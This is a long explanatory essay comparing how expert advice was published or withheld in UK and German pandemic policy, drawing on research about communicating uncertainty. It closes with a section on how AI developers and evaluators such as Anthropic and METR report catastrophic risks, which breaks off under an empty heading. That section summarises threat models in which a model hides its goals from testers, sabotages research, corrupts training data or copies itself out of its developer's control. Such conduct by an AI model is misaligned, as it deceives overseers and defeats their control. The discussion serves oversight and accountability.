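On 16 March 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people to avoid all unnecessary contact and said the government's decisions would be "led by science". For the next 74 days, nobody outside government could check that claim against the minutes of its scientific advisers' meetings.

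The published minutes gave mixed support to Johnson's claim to be "led by science". On the day he spoke, SAGE had stressed the "critical importance" of scaling up testing, yet the government had just stopped testing in the community. An opponent could have used this to challenge him, but the claim was vague enough that Johnson could have defended it by replying that SAGE had already concluded that contact tracing would lose its value as the virus spread.

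In March 2020 Vallance and other advisers spoke of "herd immunity", and many people concluded that the government meant to let the virus spread until most of the population was immune. Vallance denied that this had ever been the strategy. Sasse and colleagues found that SAGE's minutes support his denial, because the group had barely discussed the idea. Publishing the minutes earlier might have ended a rumour that damaged trust for months.

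On 9 March Whitty said that people would tire of restrictions, an idea called "behavioural fatigue", and that this view rested on behavioural science and common sense. Government sources repeatedly cited the same idea as a reason to delay a lockdown. But SAGE's group of behavioural scientists had never discussed it, and one member told Sasse and colleagues that the group would not have endorsed it. Here an adviser, not a minister, cited expertise that the relevant experts had not provided.

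SAGE and ministers differed most clearly in autumn 2020. On 21 September SAGE advised a two-week "circuit breaker" lockdown to stop an exponential rise in cases. Ministers instead relied on a 10pm curfew for pubs and a limit of six people at gatherings. SAGE published its advice three weeks later, just after Johnson announced a new system of regional restrictions, and the advice dominated the news. When ministers complained about the timing, SAGE members replied that ministers had agreed to quick publication and then stalled. Before publishing advice, officials needed permission from the decision-makers who had received it, so ministers could influence when the public learned that they had rejected it.

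Ministers were entitled to reject the advice if they explained why. They appear to have thought that a lockdown would do too much economic harm, but they published no analysis to support this. On 24 October the Treasury told journalists that it would publish one. In November, after the government had imposed a national lockdown, the chancellor and his officials insisted that no such analysis existed. The published minutes strengthened the argument for a lockdown, but cases were also rising, so it is hard to say how much the minutes contributed to the change of policy.

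The announcement on 11 May that schools would start to reopen on 1 June shows the harm in withholding evidence. Teachers and parents suspected that the scientific advice did not support the plan. The minutes, published much later, partly confirmed this, because SAGE was confident that children faced less risk than adults but was unsure about teachers and parents. The government eventually dropped the plan. One of the people Sasse and colleagues interviewed pointed out that in Denmark the infectious disease agency first published its modelling of the effects of reopening, and the teachers' unions used it as a basis for negotiating safety rules.

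### What the British inquiry concluded

In November 2025, Hallett (2025), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, reported on political decision-making in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* lists among her main findings that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020.

Her report also criticised ministers for saying they were "following the science". In a passage that East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces, she finds that the phrase was misleading because the government published so little of its economic and social advice. People thought that ministers were acting on SAGE's advice alone, which may have contributed to threats and abuse against the scientists. In a press survey in late 2021, three-quarters of the scientific advisers who took part said they had received significant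 abuse. SAGE's minutes did not attribute remarks to individuals, but this had not protected them.

Publishing the scientists' advice but not the economists' therefore created a new false impression. A parliamentary committee had identified the problem by January 2021. According to a summary that Lowry (2021) reposted, the committee welcomed the "regular drumbeat" of information from SAGE but called on the government to publish its advice on education, mental health and the economy too.

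Hallett recommended that in future emergencies governments publish scientific, economic and social advice, and the minutes of expert groups, as early as possible unless they have a good reason not to, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. In its reply, the UK Government (2026) agreed that transparency was important and promised to try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable. But its guidance commits it to publishing them only "as and when appropriate", and it wants the government of the day to weigh the risks of disclosure against factors that include public opinion. Ministers could use that discretion to delay publishing awkward advice, as SAGE members say ministers did in 2020.

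### A lawsuit and a leak in Germany

The Robert Koch Institute (RKI) is Germany's national public health agency and belongs to the health ministry. From January 2020 to July 2023 its crisis team met to assess the pandemic and coordinate the institute's work. Staff took minutes as working notes to inform colleagues who already knew the background, whereas ministers received SAGE's minutes as formal advice.

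In May 2021 Paul Schreyer, co-editor of *Multipolar*, an online magazine critical of the government's pandemic policy, sued for the minutes under freedom of information law, according to heise online's *#RKIFiles*. By its own account, the Robert Koch Institute released a version in April 2023 with many passages redacted. The magazine published it in March 2024, starting a national argument. On 30 May 2024 the institute published the minutes up to April 2021, redacting only personal data and business secrets.

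In July 2024 a group of journalists published what they said was the complete set up to 2023, along with emails and other files. They got the set from someone who had worked at the institute. The RKI condemned the release of other people's private data and would not confirm that the set was complete. Karl Lauterbach, the health minister, said the institute had been about to publish the rest anyway and that there was "nothing to hide".

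### The risk upgrade of March 2020

On 17 March 2020 the RKI raised its public rating of the risk to the population from "moderate" to "high". The previous day's minutes briefly record that staff had prepared a new assessment over the weekend, that the rating was to go up that week, and that the institute would publish it once a certain person gave the signal. In the version *Multipolar* obtained, a black bar covered that person's name.

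*Multipolar* concluded that the hidden name belonged to an outsider and that the upgrade followed a political order instead of a scientific assessment. The charge was serious because the rating helped justify closing schools and restricting movement. The institute replied that the person was on its own staff, and Lauterbach denied that there had been any political instructions. In May, the institute removed the black bar and revealed the name of Lars Schaade, its vice-president at the time.

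The name disproved the claim that an outsider was to give the signal. It did not settle who had decided on the upgrade, because the entry doesn't record whether anyone at the ministry had spoken to Schaade. The entry doesn't give the scientific reasons either. The RKI says its minutes often leave out data that attendees already knew, and it directs readers to the daily reports it published at the time. That is a fair explanation, but it also means the minutes can't prove the institute's account of the decision.

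The charge that the alarm was unsupported is weak, whoever made the decision. The World Health Organization had declared a pandemic on 11 March, and two days later SAGE thought that Britain probably had more cases than SAGE had previously expected. If a politician did press the institute to call the risk high, the evidence supported that rating. The public would still have had a right to know about the pressure, since officials presented the rating as the scientists' own.

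### Stronger and weaker charges

The critics have a better case for February 2022. Homburg and Schreyer (2024), in *RKI-Protokolle und Leak*, quote the leaked minutes of 25 February, which record that the health ministry had refused to let the risk rating fall from "very high" to "high". This contradicts Lauterbach's statement that there had been no political instructions. It also means the public rating was more alarming than the one the institute had proposed. The ministry may have had good reasons, which a one-line entry would not record, but people who saw the institute's name on the rating would have assumed it was the institute's own judgement.

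Homburg and Schreyer also rely on weaker evidence. In April 2023 the crisis team noted that the minister had declared the pandemic over and that the team could consider lowering the risk rating to "low". They take this as proof that politicians dictated the rating, but the entry records a suggestion among staff after a public announcement, not an order. They also infer that nobody wanted new scientific findings any more because the team dropped "new scientific findings" from its regular agenda in June 2020. The team could have had many more ordinary reasons for that change.

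In the leaked files, Homburg and Schreyer found two versions of the minutes of 25 March 2020, three days into Germany's first lockdown. In the earlier one, saved on the day of the meeting, a senior epidemiologist warns that it would be "daring" to credit the measures for an apparent effect, because the flu season was ending anyway. The version the institute released keeps the advice to word things carefully but leaves out her reason. Its file data show that the deputy head of the legal department last edited it in January 2023, during Schreyer's lawsuit. Homburg and Schreyer count 639 differences between the two versions, apart from formatting.

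They suspect that the institute doctored the minutes because it expected to lose the case. Schreyer had brought the lawsuit, and the evidence allows other explanations. The date of the last edit doesn't show who made each change or when, and colleagues may have tidied up a rough draft within days of the meeting. At L'Aquila too, the signed minutes left out a revealing passage that was in the draft. If the RKI had stored each version with a date that nobody could alter, it could have answered the accusation easily.

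During the vaccination campaign, politicians often spoke of a "pandemic of the unvaccinated". The leaked files also show that the RKI's experts considered this technically incorrect. If the minutes had been public, a journalist could have put that objection to the health minister while he was still using the phrase.

### Early release and forced release

No court ordered Britain's release, but it followed weeks of public criticism. It came early enough to affect decisions. Outside scientists could challenge SAGE's reasoning while SAGE was still meeting, and in October 2020, while ministers could still impose a lockdown, the public learned that they had turned one down. By the time most Germans could read the RKI's minutes, the country had lifted its last restrictions, so readers could correct the history of the pandemic but could no longer influence the policy.

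Germany was less open about its other advisers too. In *There Is No One Truth* (2026), Braun, Sell and colleagues had to screen 984 documents, including replies to parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests, to identify six committees that advised German governments between 2021 and 2023. By 2022, Britain had put more than 1,200 of SAGE's papers and minutes online, according to the Government Office for Science's *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence* (2022).

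Neither route led to heavy consequences for individuals. British ministers had to defend their decisions during the pandemic and again before the inquiry, but Johnson had left office over other matters in 2022, long before the inquiry reported. In Germany, Wolfgang Kubicki, a vice-president of the parliament from a party in coalition with Lauterbach's, called on Lauterbach to resign over the leaked minutes. Lauterbach stayed until the government changed in 2025. Jens Spahn, the minister responsible in March 2020, had left the post in 2021.

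The RKI's minutes were easier to misread than SAGE's. They were terse notes, published years later without context, and the redactions encouraged readers to assume the worst. SAGE wrote in full sentences for ministers who had not been at the meetings, and published its minutes with a warning that readers should view them in context, as in the *Thirty-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2020). But SAGE's minutes were also harder to misread because they revealed less. SAGE's drafting process would probably have removed a blunt note that a ministry had overruled its experts.

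The RKI's staff could be blunt because they did not expect the public to read their minutes. If they had known that the minutes would come out within a month, they might have left out the ministry's refusal or discussed it by telephone, as officials elsewhere have deleted messages to avoid disclosure. The British and German records can't show whether staff would write notes as frank as the RKI's if they expected early publication. The institute could have avoided much of the dispute without publishing its minutes, by issuing a page with each change in its risk rating that stated the reasons, who approved the change and whether the ministry had asked for it.

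## How the public responds to published doubt and disagreement

Officials who keep expert meetings closed often argue that people who see experts doubting or disagreeing will panic or stop trusting them. At the L'Aquila trial, Bertolaso cited the risk of panic, and the British government reassured the public about BSE because it feared an overreaction. Researchers have tested parts of this claim.

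### Fear of panic

Sociologists, Enrico Quarantelli among the first, have studied disasters since the 1950s and found that people rarely flee without regard for others. They are more likely to look for relatives, ask neighbours and leave too late.

Officials may have a milder fear, that too many people will leave. Three Mile Island gives this fear some support. About 140,000 people left within days, far more than the governor had advised to go. Their departure was more orderly than panicked, and they had heard officials contradict each other all weekend, so we can't tell whether honest doubt or the contradictions moved them.

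Survey experiments can test whether admitting doubt in a message upsets people, makes them trust the speaker less or changes what they intend to do, but they can't reproduce an evacuation.

### Doubt in numbers and doubt in words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in Britain. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

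On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when the report didn't mention doubt, 4.31 when it gave a range and 3.51 when it expressed doubt in words. The drop with the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers fell only with the verbal version, from 4.55 to 4.19. Neither way of expressing doubt affected people's mood.

Across the first four experiments, expressing uncertainty about a number as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by a negligible 0.03. Expressing it in words lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. If trust follows a bell curve, someone shown no uncertainty would trust the number more than someone shown a range about 54 times in 100, and more than someone shown the words about 65 times in 100. A result of 50 would mean no difference.

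The comparison is a little unfair, because the range showed that the estimate was good to within 5 per cent, while "somewhat higher or lower" left readers to guess the size of the error. Some of the lost trust may have been a sensible response to getting less information. Expert committees often express their doubts in words like these, as SAGE did with its "medium confidence" labels.

Ranges may also do little harm because readers don't take them in fully. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In the third, people trusted a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 less when it was followed by "(±99,000)" than when it appeared alone, but not significantly less when the same range was written as 17,000 to 215,000. A resident who hears that the risk to a dam is "between 1 and 20 per cent" may not register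 how much worse a 20 per cent risk is than a 1 per cent risk.

The fourth experiment used a national sample and migration figures, a much more contentious subject. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but being told about the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. In the fifth, van der Bles and colleagues persuaded BBC News to vary a live article about unemployment in October 2019. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The survey respondents were self-selected and already thought well of the statisticians.

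None of the five experiments found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. They dealt with facts about the present that few readers would worry about.

### Open and vague messages about vaccines

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) compared open descriptions of a vaccine's good or bad features with vague ones. Their experiments involved more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. In the examples given by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, an open but negative message might describe a hypothetical vaccine as less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while a vague one called it "sufficiently effective", with "acceptable" side effects.

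Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues read the results as showing that willingness was barely lower after the bad news than after the vague message, so an official who chose vagueness would have lost trust for almost no gain in willingness.

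A reader who wants a vaccine less after being told it is less safe than usual has understood the message, so the fall in willingness to be vaccinated isn't clearly a harm of openness either.

In a British trial from April 2021, researchers rewrote a message designed to persuade people to get vaccinated so that it set out benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers overall found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and that those who had been neutral or negative about the vaccine, the people officials most fear losing, found it slightly more so. Survey evidence points the same way. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about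 61 per cent of the 265 felt that key information had been missing. But people often explain their doubts afterwards in whatever way makes them sound most reasonable.

Admitting doubt might also protect an official if the news later gets worse. Stedtnitz and colleagues tested this on 2,165 people in Britain in December 2020. Participants saw an estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or safety. Some also saw a range, with or without an explanation of why the estimate could not be more exact. All of them then read an update that moved the estimate to the worst end of the range. For example, the estimated rate of serious side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000.

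At first, seeing the range did not measurably reduce people's willingness to take the vaccine. People who also read the explanation rated the vaccine's safety 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale, which was the only measurable harm. After bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen only the estimate. The result for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant.

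Stedtnitz and colleagues think the range worked by preparing people for the worse figure, and people who had seen the range were indeed more likely to say they had expected the update. But they mostly did not rate the vaccine as any safer or more effective than people who had not seen the range. It is unclear why being less surprised would affect people's plans but not their beliefs about the vaccine.

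### When the experts disagree

When experts disagree, readers have to decide whom to believe, which is harder than accepting from a range that nobody knows exactly. Drawing on Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of earlier experiments, Stedtnitz and colleagues conclude that people react worst to uncertainty that comes from disagreement among experts, and least badly to uncertainty that comes from the limits of the data or method.

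A committee can often present the same doubts as either a range or a disagreement. The five dam engineers could announce that the risk is probably about 2 per cent but could be as high as 20, or that four of them think the dam fairly safe and one thinks it dangerous. The range would probably reduce trust in them less, but the disagreement is more informative, because it shows that 20 per cent is one engineer's view and gives people a reason to ask why.

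Publishing a disagreement can reassure people who had imagined a bigger one. In an experiment in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people read that 90 per cent of medical scientists agreed about vaccination. They rated the risk of vaccines at 2.93 on average, against 3.51 in a control group, and supported vaccination more. They also learned that one scientist in ten did not agree, but the control group had guessed that only 84 per cent agreed. The control group had only 43 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

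In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (April 2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues found the opposite effect when officials emphasized doubt. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page reported the scientific consensus that there is no link. The new page stated that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link. The researchers showed 2,989 American adults the old page, the new page, or neither.

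The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) found that people who read the new page judged vaccines to be riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated, trusted the CDC less and were more inclined to accept conspiracy theories. The effect was similar whatever their politics.

This study is a poor reason for officials to hide a committee's doubts. CIDRAP's *Words matter* shows that the new page also alleged that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Readers who trusted the CDC less may have been responding to that accusation rather than to the doubt. More importantly, the page expressed more doubt than the evidence justified. Böhm's team do not regard their result as an argument against openness, and recommend that agencies present any uncertainty alongside everything else known on the subject. A committee that publishes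 a dissenting opinion could follow this advice by stating how many members share it and what evidence they rely on.

### Trust, belief and behaviour

Officials often speak of "public confidence" as if it were one thing, but the experiments measured several, and they do not always move together.

| What people read | Trust in the source | Belief about the facts | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
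| A range around a statistic (van der Bles and colleagues) | No clear change | Slightly less trust in the number | Not measured |
| Doubt in words (van der Bles and colleagues) | Slightly lower | Much less trust in the number | Not measured |
| A vaccine's faults (Petersen and colleagues) | Higher | Fewer conspiracy beliefs than after vagueness | Lower |
| A range, then bad news (Stedtnitz and colleagues) | Not measured | Little difference | Higher, at least for effectiveness |
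| Exaggerated doubt (*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*) | Lower | Vaccines seem riskier | Lower |

The vaccine studies also differ from L'Aquila in what doubt leads people to do. Doubt gives people a reason not to follow official advice to get vaccinated, but when officials have told them they need do nothing, it gives them a reason to take precautions. An open message that made residents a little more worried about an earthquake might have led some of them to go outdoors on the night of 5 April. Counting every rise in worry as a harm therefore assumes that the reassurance is right.

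Research on weather comes closer to that situation, but the results conflict. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who were shown the uncertainty in a forecast took precautions more often when they were worth taking and less often when they weren't. They also cite Morton and colleagues, who found people less willing to act on climate change when the probability of extreme weather was given as a range. Both cases differ too much from living near a dam or a fault line to settle what residents there would do.

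### Whether openness can harm deserved trust

Some supporters of openness would keep it even if it reduced trust. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some people consider openness about vaccines an ethical imperative, and that some countries require a patient's informed consent. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John disputes that scientists have a general duty to be open.

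1. Most people cannot check a scientific claim themselves, so they have to rely on scientists.
2. They can do so sensibly if they believe that scientists accept only claims that meet high standards, and that such claims are good enough for everyone else.
3. Many people have a false idea of how good science works. They may imagine, for example, that scientists never argue about how to present a result.
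4. Opening up scientific work shows people that real scientists don't match this idea.
5. Some will conclude that the scientists have failed to meet the standards, and will stop trusting claims that deserve their trust.

John's main example is the theft of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009. In the emails, scientists were rude about critics and discussed how to draw a graph. Several inquiries found no fraud, but many readers took the emails as proof of it.

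The survey experiments barely test John's argument. A range is a finished result prepared for the public, while John is concerned with what people see when they watch experts at work. No experiment described here gave participants a transcript of experts arguing. Critics of the German pandemic agency treated its terse minutes as evidence of deceit, much as John would predict, although in at least one case they had found a real contradiction.

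His argument is weakest as a policy for officials. It shows that secrecy can protect trust in experts who deserve it, but secrecy protects trust in undeserving experts equally well, and the people who decide what to keep secret usually want to be trusted. It also ignores what happens when the secret gets out and people learn both that science is untidy and that someone hid this from them. Another reply is that we should correct the false idea in step 3. Byron Hyde argues in *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) that people trust science too much for the wrong reasons and should learn that it is the work of fallible humans. That would take years of teaching, which is too slow to help committees meeting now.

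### Trustworthiness

In her BBC lectures *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should trust those who are honest, competent and reliable, and distrust the rest. She thinks the whole debate is wrong to aim for more trust as such, because trusting a liar is a mistake. To tell whom to trust, people need information they can follow and check, and a chance to ask questions.

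Publishing everything may not build trust. O'Neill pointed out that trust seemed to have declined as openness increased. She also thought that people who expect the public to read every word may massage the truth. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, so the first task is to prevent deception.

By her standard, the rise in trust that Petersen and colleagues measured is good only if the authorities deserved it. An agency could learn from their results to admit small faults and hide large ones. A fall in trust can also be the correct response. Van der Bles and colleagues make this point about their own results, since people who first learn that unemployment figures are estimates should trust those figures a little less.

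A short page and a full transcript can serve different readers. By O'Neill's argument, a page that gives the engineers' odds and reasons is better for residents than a 200-page transcript that none of them will read. But a journalist or a judge may need the transcript, because deception about a private meeting is hard to prove without a record of it. The people of L'Aquila could not have shown that "favourable" was the official's own idea until Salvatori's notes came out at the trial.

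### Reasons that outsiders can follow

In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen develops O'Neill's worry about massaging the truth. Experts are useful because training lets them see reasons that other people miss. Openness requires them to justify their decisions to people who often can't follow those reasons. An expert may then invent a different reason for the public, which is the deception O'Neill feared. Or the expert may stop acting on the real reason and do only what outsiders would accept. Nguyen considers the second response worse because, although nobody has lied, the public has lost the expertise it needed.

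Suppose the engineer puts the dam's risk at 20 per cent because the seepage looks wrong, a judgement based on thirty years of looking at dams. That reason will seem weak in published minutes. The engineer could instead cite a gauge reading that played no part in the estimate, or lower the estimate to 5 per cent, which the gauges support. Unlike the reputational pressure in the economists' models, the pressure to give a reason that looks convincing in print could affect an engineer who doesn't care about the next appointment.

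The Fed's committee members began quoting more numbers, but we can't tell from a count of those numbers whether members were better prepared or had turned to the kind of argument that outsiders respect.

Nguyen still sees a reason to observe experts, because it also exposes bias and corruption, and he treats the choice as a trade-off. If nobody may question an expert's hunch, the expert can use it to hide an employer's interest. But the trade-off is less severe if a committee publishes probabilities as well as arguments. An engineer can write down "20 per cent, from the look of the seepage" without having to convince anyone, and outsiders can judge such hunches by how well the same engineer does on test questions with known answers. Some readers of the minutes will also be dam engineers, who know what bad seepage looks like.

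### From a screen to an emergency

Most participants in these studies read a message on a screen and answered questions a few minutes later. In the first three experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, they earned £1.20 for about 12 minutes. In Stedtnitz and colleagues' study, a few questions about age and background stood in for the months between the first estimate and the bad news. Such experiments are good at isolating the effect of one sentence because participants are randomly assigned to read it. They can't show how frightened people respond when they also hear a rival politician's version and a neighbour's rumour, or whether people who say they would take a vaccine turn up for it.

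A small average drop in trust can also include large drops among a few people, who are the ones officials worry about. If one reader in 20 lost four points of trust on a seven-point scale and the rest lost none, the average would fall by only 0.2 points, about as much as it fell when readers saw a range in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues. In a valley of 10,000 people, one in 20 is 500, enough to block a narrow road. Nothing in the results suggests that trust fell this way, but a small average drop doesn't rule it out.

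The experiments also differ from the release of minutes in who discloses the doubt. The message that people read in the experiments was usually candid from the start, and candour may earn some credit. When minutes come out after a reassurance, people learn both that there was doubt and that the official did not mention it. To test the effect of this, researchers could tell one group of residents that a dam poses "no danger" and show them the next day that one engineer in five had put the risk at 20 per cent. Another group would hear about that engineer at once. The researchers could then record who trusts the official and who signs up for flood alerts, which takes some effort and so is better evidence than a stated intention. The difference in trust between the groups would measure how much trust the official loses by having left out the doubt, apart from any loss caused by the doubt itself.

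## What AI developers and evaluators record and publish

AI developers test their own models, decide when to release them, sell access to them and tell the public about the risks. Outsiders rarely know enough to contradict them, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, staff experts assess the dangers and draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The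 board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

The chief executive also speaks for the company, so he is both the dam's owner and the official on the radio. The board could be a forum by Bovens's definition, since it can question and dismiss him, but it meets in private.

### Who can stop a release

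At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI's system cards often give the group's conclusion, but not how its members were split. Google DeepMind's published framework names internal councils that may review a dangerous model, but it doesn't explain what happens if a council and the executives disagree.

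In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. The institute also said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. For governance and accountability, it gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+.

The institute is a campaigning body, so its grades need some caution. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the index takes into account whether companies endorsed the statement. Seven outside reviewers set the grades, including the president of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute publishes only the average, so readers can't tell whether the seven agreed. But the institute's point about OpenAI doesn't depend on the grades, because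 OpenAI's own framework gave the company's leaders the final decision.

### What each document contains

Companies and evaluators publish several kinds of document about AI risk, and some reveal much more of the reasoning than others.

| Document | Conclusions | Reasons | Disagreement | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Yes | Mostly test results | Seldom | No |
| Risk report | Yes | Yes, apart from redactions | Only if the company includes it | No |
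| Outside review | Yes | Yes, apart from redactions | Between the reviewer and the company | No |
| Government test report | Technical findings, seldom a verdict on safety | In part | Seldom | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | Yes, with references | As uncertainty, without names | No |

None of these would show a reader an exchange like the one about energy in the L'Aquila draft minutes.

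### A risk report, step by step

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* is 102 pages long and covers four dangers. A model might sabotage the organisation that uses it, automate research so fast that it upsets the balance of power, help small groups make known chemical or biological weapons, or help better-resourced groups make new kinds. The chapter on sabotage is the longest.

1. Anthropic's staff rely heavily on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, for coding and other work. The model might tamper with that work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives priority to cases that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2 to 3 per cent.
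2. Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, give some idea of what goals to expect. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous goals, and believes that it does not pursue any consistently.
3. A model with such goals might have hidden them from the testers. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is too unreliable at complex tasks, and too limited in the reasoning it can do out of sight, to invalidate the tests.
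4. If the model did try to cause harm, the company's monitoring and security controls might catch it.
5. Anthropic then considers eight pathways to harm. The model might do deliberately poor safety research, hide flaws in code to help later models, corrupt those models' training data, or copy itself out of the company's control. It might also sabotage decisions inside a government.
6. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

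This is much more useful to a critic than a bare conclusion, because the critic can challenge a particular step. For example, if models can recognise when someone is testing them, the tests in step 2 are weaker evidence and the argument depends more on step 3.

The verdict is harder to challenge because it is in words rather than numbers. "Very low but not negligible" could mean one chance in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and Anthropic's own assessors might disagree about its meaning as much as Sherman Kent's colleagues did about "serious possibility". The report also covers some judgements much more briefly than others. The chapter on sabotage is 45 pages long, and the chapter on automated research is five. Four pages describe the benefits of having Anthropic at the front of the field. Anthropic concludes in the summary that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but the section that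 weighs all the risks against the benefits is less than a page long.

Under the policy, colleagues' criticisms of a draft go to the chief executive, the board and the trust, but Anthropic does not have to publish them. Anthropic (2025) did publish two reviews with its pilot report on sabotage, one by its own team and one by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by an AI model, in a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review might catch errors, but a model with hidden goals would have good reason to approve the assessment.

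The reports also have a publication lag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the August report came out on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July. The policy allows this gap of 30 days and requires a new report every three to six months. A model that staff began using on 16 July might therefore not appear in a risk report until the following February. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if Anthropic itself judges that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

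### Where METR disagreed

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. Two months later METR (2026) was much more critical of the five pages on automated research, in which Anthropic had rated the risk "very low". It did not think the report's evidence adequately supported that rating.

Part of the case was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR criticised its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A small sample can miss a common view. For example, if 26 per cent of staff thought a model could do their job, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in 20. METR also pointed out that the overall argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed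 up research before it fully automated it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Someone who compared only the two conclusions would miss METR's statement that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

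METR published two versions of this review, with an appendix on the differences. One reviewed the chapter as METR first received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommended that readers use the first version.

METR's reviews of the August report came out in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the report's internal version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

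Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report also omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic invited METR to do a review anyway, but it could choose not to next time.

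### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's policy allows redactions to a risk report for reasons that include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. In the February report, it removed one entire appendix, including the title.

Reviewers can judge redactions only if they see the redacted text. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot report with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR recorded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages that the public did not, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

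METR had much more access in a later project, but Anthropic also redacted much more of what METR wrote. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that METR's team had some disagreements, which METR disclosed to its readers.

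METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

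Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

### Evaluators inside the company

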